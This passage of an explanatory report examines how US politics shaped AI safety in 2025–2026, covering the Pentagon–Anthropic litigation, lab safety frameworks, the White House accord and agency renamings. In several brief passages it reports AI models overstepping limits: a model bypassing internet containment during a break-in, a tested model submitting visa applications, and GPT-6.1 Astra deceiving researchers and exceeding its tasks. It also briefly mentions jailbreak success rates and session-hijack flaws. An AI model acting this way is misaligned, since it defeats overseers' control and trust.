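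At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

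### The penalties

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fights. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowed up to six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help.

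Hegseth then banned companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He mocked the company's "defective altruism" and promised the troops "a better and more patriotic service". He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, his under secretary Emil Michael, who had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

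Civilian agencies also stopped using Claude, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Office of Personnel Management. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and the government offered no evidence against that estimate.

### Two courts, two explanations

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 26 March, Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and one of the designations. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined to suspend the other designation. Its judges were reluctant to manage the military's purchases of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United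 States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

| | Section 3252 of defence procurement law | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ruled | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |
| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

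Lin also struck down Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access its models through a back door, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its only remaining argument was "trust", which officials said Anthropic had lost partly by speaking to the press. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", and concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

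The D.C. Circuit read the statute before it more broadly (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found no link between that advocacy and the penalty.

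Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to cover sabotage and deception, not a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next company would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had underestimated the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

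Both accounts of the motive can be partly true, since the courts were judging different acts. The contract explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why a housing regulator had to stop too, or why an office furniture maker that also sells to the army should have had to give up its Claude subscription. Those wider restrictions look like punishment, and Trump's own words suggest what it was for.

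On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, but Lin's ruling protects the company's other business.

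Anthropic's supporters came from more than one side of politics. The libertarian Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union both filed briefs for it, as did a group of Catholic theologians and some employees of OpenAI and Google.

### What the rival firms accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon a few hours after Trump's post. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company shares both of Anthropic's limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". OpenAI also says it told the government not to designate Anthropic a risk. Yet its contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had refused.

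The difference is in how the contract defines the limits. OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If none of these requires it, the clause forbids nothing. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) pointed out that no law bans lethal autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so officials can't loosen the limits by changing policy later.

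Within days of the deal, Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's assurances about surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including through data bought from private companies. Warren still worried about data on Americans that the military gathers while looking for something else.

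OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording. It runs the models from the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters, and involves its own cleared staff. If these safeguards work as described, they could prevent more than Anthropic's unenforceable terms did. They also give OpenAI more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had, since Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model after installation. If the Pentagon had mainly feared interference by a supplier, it should have worried more about OpenAI. It didn't, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the refused clause was decisive, but makes the claim of a security risk look weak.

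Other companies accepted similar wording. Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. Warren counts eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the merged SpaceX and xAI, whose agreements of 1 May permit all "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Pentagon had not told Congress what safeguards, if any, those agreements contain.

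By September Michael said that about 90% of the military's classified work had moved off Claude, and that soldiers liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok faster. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes his view that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic. Avoiding reliance on one model is an ordinary commercial reason to add other suppliers, but not to exclude Anthropic.

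Anthropic kept its two limits, but they no longer apply to most of the work they were written for. During the dispute, Trump also extended the word "woke" to a rule that a person should decide whom a weapon kills. Critics had usually used it for chatbots that lectured people about gender or drew the Founding Fathers inaccurately.

### Refusals on weapons and hacking tightened

Complaints about "woke AI" do not seem to have discredited refusals in general, since developers mostly tightened their refusals on weapons. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its strictest protections yet, including classifiers that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it couldn't rule that out.

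Anthropic had published a test of an earlier version that February. Of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a Claude model, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals in ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, so few customers notice the protection and politicians have little to campaign against.

OpenAI added stronger biological safeguards when it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. That summer, even xAI added filters for biological and chemical weapons to Grok 4. To limit hacking, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in 2026, and OpenAI began asking security researchers to verify their identities before its models would fully help them.

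Anthropic's usage policy offers the clearest comparison because the company changed its rules on political content and on dangerous uses at the same time. In August 2025, three weeks after Trump's order on "woke AI", it relaxed its broad ban on lobbying and campaign material to allow ordinary political discussion and research. The same update spelled out its ban on help with weapons of mass destruction and added detailed rules against hacking. If Anthropic had simply lost faith in refusals, it would have loosened both sets of rules. Loosening only the political rules is consistent with responding to political complaints, but also with having become better at telling a policy essay from a disinformation campaign.

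Developers had good reason to tighten the weapons rules, because their models had become better at biology and hacking. Trump's officials also wanted protection against those dangers. Politics may still have kept developers from going further. Recent models also complied with some of the harmful requests that Li and colleagues sent them, so announcing a filter doesn't prove that a model is safe.

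The government did object when refusals interfered with its own work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Lin doesn't describe the prompts, but an agency that studies epidemics would naturally ask about pathogens. Anthropic arranged suitable access for the agency, but the government's lawyers later cited the episode against the company. Nothing suggests that Anthropic relaxed its rules for everyone else.

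### Lawsuits over harm to children

While politicians complained that chatbots refused too much, some parents went to court over chatbots they said should have refused more. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself following months of conversations with ChatGPT.

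OpenAI and Character.AI both added restrictions. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A month later it reported that, by its own measure, an update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in conversations about self-harm and other mental health crises by 65% to 80%. In November, Character.AI stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations.

In an amended complaint, the Raines allege that when OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it took suicide off its list of forbidden content and told its models instead to take care in risky situations. If that's right, a revision that OpenAI presented as a defence of intellectual freedom also loosened a rule that had nothing to do with politics. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. There is also a respectable argument for the change, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk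 to.

Officials from both parties have taken up these complaints. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a ban on AI companions for minors in October 2025. Florida, whose attorney general is a Republican, sued OpenAI in June 2026. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight more states sued in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. A developer that loosened its protections for children to please one party would risk lawsuits from officials in both.

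Even xAI gave way to this kind of pressure. At the start of 2026, users of X used Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it made about three million in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and British regulators and California's attorney general opened investigations. Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship", but by mid-January xAI had limited image-making on X to paying users and blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

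### How strong is the causal evidence?

The political coding of safety seems to have affected refusals on contested political questions and contractual limits on military use. The evidence is better for the military limits. Hegseth's memo, the emails and the contracts show what the government demanded and which companies agreed. They don't show that OpenAI or Google would have insisted on stricter terms without the threat to Anthropic, because both had their own reasons to want the business.

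xAI is the only developer whose owner openly asked for its models to answer political questions differently. At OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, the evidence of political influence consists of timing and a few telling word choices, and all three had begun reducing refusals or working on even-handedness before Trump returned to office. He may have sped up changes that were coming anyway, and internal messages from late 2024 and early 2025 could settle whether he did. Jordan asked the companies for their messages with the Biden administration about AI "censorship", but a fair inquiry would also ask for their messages with the Trump administration.

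## Has politics changed developers' safety testing and commitments?

Developers have promised to take precautions before releasing a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities, letting outsiders check the results, and stopping work if they can't make it safe. Between 2023 and 2026, they kept most of the testing but weakened their promises to stop work. Anthropic publicly cited the political climate as one of its reasons.

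| Safeguard | In 2023–24 | Later form | Stated reason | Voluntary or required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Stop if protections fall behind a model's abilities | Dropped in February 2026, though Anthropic says it may still pause | Unclear test results, weak regulation, competition | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's list of dangers | Weapons, hacking, persuasion, autonomy | Since April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-improvement | Focus on severe, measurable harms | Voluntary, but California makes large developers follow the framework they publish |
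| A published safety framework | Companies' own choice | A legal duty for large developers | Transparency | Required in California since January 2026 |
| Reporting test results to Washington | Biden's order compelled it | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Barrier to innovation | No federal duty |
| Government testing | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Agreements with three more companies in May 2026 | Cyberattacks | Voluntary |
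| Outside auditors | A general pledge of outside testing | Six companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Public trust | Voluntary |

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic had to add stricter protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

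Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that rule. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said its tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

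Anthropic also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate", in which Washington put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. It added that no company could meet the policy's highest requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals on which Anthropic will grade itself, but the company says they aren't "hard commitments". Anthropic must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review it. It said in February that its current models didn't yet require such a review. In April, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026), the company gave its Long-Term Benefit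 Trust, which helps choose its board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

So Anthropic now discloses more but commits to less. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. TIME also reported that Anthropic still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise therefore wouldn't require a delay if they believed Anthropic was behind, however dangerous they thought the work was.

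People close to the policy disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped to shape the original approach, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. The writer had hoped that company policies would become a minimum standard for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best available if it was weak. But in the essay's discussion on LessWrong, a commenter quoted an earlier text promising to delay development "if needed" and found it odd to read an unstated exception for what rivals do into that promise. The commenter has the stronger argument, because readers could reasonably take a promise to pause to mean that the company would pause.

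### The other developers' frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and models that act on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI narrowed the main list to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It moved persuasion to its usage rules and Model Spec, and said the framework should focus on harms as large as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

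Persuasion is the danger closest to politics, because work on it can resemble the fight against "misinformation" that Republicans resented, so a political motive for the change is conceivable. But in September 2025, under the same president, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its own Frontier Safety Framework, even though Google had a lot of federal business to protect.

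OpenAI's 2025 version also lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Google similarly wrote in February 2025 that its protections would benefit society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

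Meta and xAI started later. Meta's framework, from February 2025, covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta says it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk and would not release one that posed a "high" risk until it had reduced the danger. xAI published a draft the same month and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August, six weeks after releasing Grok 4. One of the framework's release criteria is that a model lie less than half the time on an honesty benchmark.

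Developers can shorten their safety testing without changing their safety frameworks. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with several months for GPT-4, and attributed the change to competition. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information about three weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament later accused Google of breaking an international pledge made in Seoul in 2024 to be open about its safety tests.

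### Government testing without a duty to take part

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. Both kept working with it after the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. Its testers could take over a user's session about half the time by combining the flaws with another technique. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

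The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to federal testing, but not Meta. The June order gave national security agencies a second route to early access, which also depends on developers agreeing. More companies allow federal testing than in 2024, but any of them can withdraw, and officials who find something alarming can only try to persuade the developer to act on it.

### Laws that turned promises into duties

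Anthropic counts it as a success of its original policy that California, New York and the European Union started to require safety frameworks.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same | Give regulators a framework and a risk report on each model |
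| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws put their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and forbids false or misleading statements about how a company carries out its framework. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet such requirements.

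New York's legislators had passed a tougher bill in June 2025, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. She signed it that December, about a week after Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws. Either industry lobbying or the wish for a consistent national standard could explain her changes, but she didn't abandon the bill after Trump's order.

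The fines in the two states are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million, or 3%.

SB 53's threshold also leaves a gap. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which implies that the law did not require Anthropic to publish a safety report when it released most of them. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway.

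SB 53 has at least given critics a law to cite when they think a developer has broken its safety commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with advanced hacking abilities, without protections that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Before SB 53, the dispute would have been only about whether OpenAI had kept its word. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in also cites the law to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own.

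### Who signed the European code?

The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show compliance, and the European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most powerful models and usually requires outside evaluators to test them.

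Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, though Google warned that the rules could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and called the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

xAI's choice is revealing. A company that sold its chatbot as the cure for "woke AI" accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and rejected the others. If Elon Musk had regarded every safeguard as a left-wing project, that would have been the first chapter to reject. Meta's refusal had less effect than it seems, because the Act still applies to Meta, which must show regulators by other means that it complies.

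### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page accord with Trump. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, were not among the six. The companies agreed to set up four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

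- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Duball also quotes him as saying it was "very hard" to have somebody "get into these models", which is roughly what an auditor would do under the accord.

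*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices. The accord's main additions were therefore the auditor and the board committee. Internal controls had failed before. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

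The follow-up came faster than for most voluntary pledges. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the new task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. According to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

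Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and that a firm might end up reviewing controls it had helped to design. Her company sells such audits, so she stands to gain from strict qualifications, but the accord does leave the term undefined. Biden's commitments had the same weakness. When the first seven companies signed them in July 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do it.

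### Models that developers held back

Two developers withheld models on safety grounds in 2026, although no American law required them to. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in the spring because of its hacking ability. On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*.

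Withholding a nearly finished model is expensive, so these decisions are better evidence of caution than a published policy. OpenAI may also have been protecting its own interests, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and the company was already being blamed for one break-in.

### Do companies keep their promises?

In the most detailed outside audit, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that Biden had obtained. Fifteen of the companies had signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024 (White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024)). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%.

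The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would get a zero. The scores are therefore limited evidence about security, but they do show that outsiders couldn't confirm that most of the companies had kept their word.

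A single audit can't show whether compliance fell after Trump returned to office. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause, has had a panel of experts grade AI companies more than once.

| Company | Grade, December 2024 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| xAI | D− | D |
| Meta | F | D |

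All five grades rose in the year that Vance disparaged "hand-wringing about safety" and Trump ordered agencies to avoid "woke AI". Part of the rise may come from the grading, because the institute changed its criteria between the two editions. Meta and xAI also gained from publishing a framework for the first time. The grades were still poor, and none of the five companies scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human ability. The grades also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pause rule. But if political pressure had caused a general retreat from safety work in 2025, some of them should have fallen.

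Companies report some of their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company itself judged the risk minimal, which is plausible, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

### Politics, competition or fear of another break-in?

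The timing fits competition better than political pressure. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, published before Trump won the election, already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Google and OpenAI wrote their own versions in early 2025. Companies also raced while Biden was president, and they had reason to worry about losing customers to a faster rival under any administration. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had pushed for quicker testing and that the company had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

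Anthropic dropped its pause rule on the same day that Hegseth gave it an ultimatum over Claude, but the ultimatum probably wasn't the reason. Hegseth wanted the company to give up contract terms on weapons and surveillance, which it refused to do two days later. He hadn't asked it to change its safety policy, and it couldn't have written a comprehensive new one in a day.

Comparing companies by their closeness to the government also counts against the simple story that contractors dropped safeguards to please the president. xAI, whose owner had campaigned for Trump, finished its first safety framework after Trump took office. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump. OpenAI still shelved a model over safety. Anthropic,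 which fought the administration in court, gave up the firmest promise. There are too few companies, with too many other differences between them, for this comparison to rule out political influence.

Legal duties appear to have protected some measures. Published frameworks survived and became compulsory in California, while the promise to pause, which no American law requires, was dropped. But legislators had mostly copied the practices that companies minded least, so those might have survived without a law. Biden's reporting rule allows a better comparison, because the same measure was compulsory until January 2025 and voluntary afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI kept sharing models with government testers. The other developers had no such agreements until May 2026, so for more than a year the federal government had no general right to see their results.

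SB 53 could also lead companies to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. Anthropic replaced its pause rule with nonbinding goals eight weeks after the law took effect, but it did not cite the risk of fines as a reason, and its separate compliance document weakens that explanation. Legislators could reduce this incentive by setting minimum standards themselves.

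Incidents explain the accord better than a change of ideology does. Trump dismissed warnings about AI on 13 September and signed the accord 16 days later. In between, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good. The midterms were five weeks away. That electoral pressure was also political, but it pushed a Republican president towards safeguards.

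Politics probably did the most damage indirectly, by helping to prevent a US federal law that binds every developer. Anthropic had expected its early promises to lead to such rules, and when they didn't, its executives were unwilling to be the only ones keeping the most burdensome promise. Partisan coding is only part of the reason no law passed, since industry lobbying and older disputes over government power also played a role. Anthropic also had a problem with inconclusive tests, which even a sympathetic Congress would not have solved.

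## Can new names or new alliances undo the coding?

Within four months of Vance's Paris speech, Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies. Renaming a safeguard is one way to remove it from a partisan dispute, and changing who campaigns for it is another. Advocates disagree, though, about whether to avoid both parties or accept help from either.

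### Two testing bodies drop "safety"

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance spoke, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems including AI-made images of child abuse.

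Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, the government gave up little by ruling out work on bias, and it distanced the institute from the subject American conservatives resented most. The government was still concerned about loss of control. Ten days later, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a ministerial statement warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute still defines its mission broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

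The new name bothered other people. The AI Now Institute, a research group, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory showed the government turning towards military uses of AI, which have their own dangers.

On 3 June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", then made national security the new body's main standard. CAISI would test models, by voluntary agreement, for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems and resist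 foreign rules that burden American companies.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the same core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Lutnick's list of tasks includes weapons and hacking, which supports MacKenzie's view. But Lutnick didn't mention loss of control, as Carvao's view would suggest, although he did want CAISI to look for covert misbehaviour in foreign models.

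The new name may have helped the tests survive, but it did not make the agency stable. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the agency had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Democrats already doubt that Trump's government can regulate AI well, and they have little reason to trust an agency that reports to the White House and no longer publishes its research.

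### Trump renames the technology

The "Super Intelligence" in the agency's latest name comes from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. He told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

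For now, "super intelligence" covers everything federal law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. A program that recommends films would qualify. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress. The deadline was 28 November.

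Trump said he wanted a new name because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House added that the old name implied that the tools merely copy human thinking. Trump had asked his followers on Truth Social to choose a name, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". But the only other option was "superior intelligence", so nobody could vote to keep the old name. Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that when YouGov included the old name, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Lawler describes the new name as part of an effort to counter a public backlash that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared would hold the technology back.

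Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the term already had a meaning. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. Sanders and Casar had proposed banning such AI six days before the order, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Because the government now uses almost the same word for all AI, the bill's opponents can more easily present it as a ban on the whole technology. The name could also frighten people. Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), thought "super" sounded far more worrying than "artificial".

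Companies adjusted their language to their audience. Nvidia's Jensen Huang began calling data centres "super intelligence factories", and Elon Musk corrected himself after saying "AI" at the White House. Representatives of some AI companies told Lawler they would use "SI" with the president and federal agencies, while others didn't expect the term to catch on anywhere else.

Trump pressed harder on 8 October, warning that he would consider anyone who refused the term "Super Intelligence" an "ENEMY", without explaining what would follow. In late November he rebuked the Fox News host Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026). He also claimed that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the new term mandatory, although the commission oversees financial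 markets, not broadcasters.

The order is a good test of what a name can do alone, because it changed no safeguard or law. Trump's approval on AI was 31% in the AP-NORC poll just before he signed it and 30% in polling that CNN cited two months later. The polls are different, but they show no sign that the name helped. Trump may even have created a new way to signal politics by treating the word as a test of loyalty, since an official who now writes "AI" could seem to be defying him.

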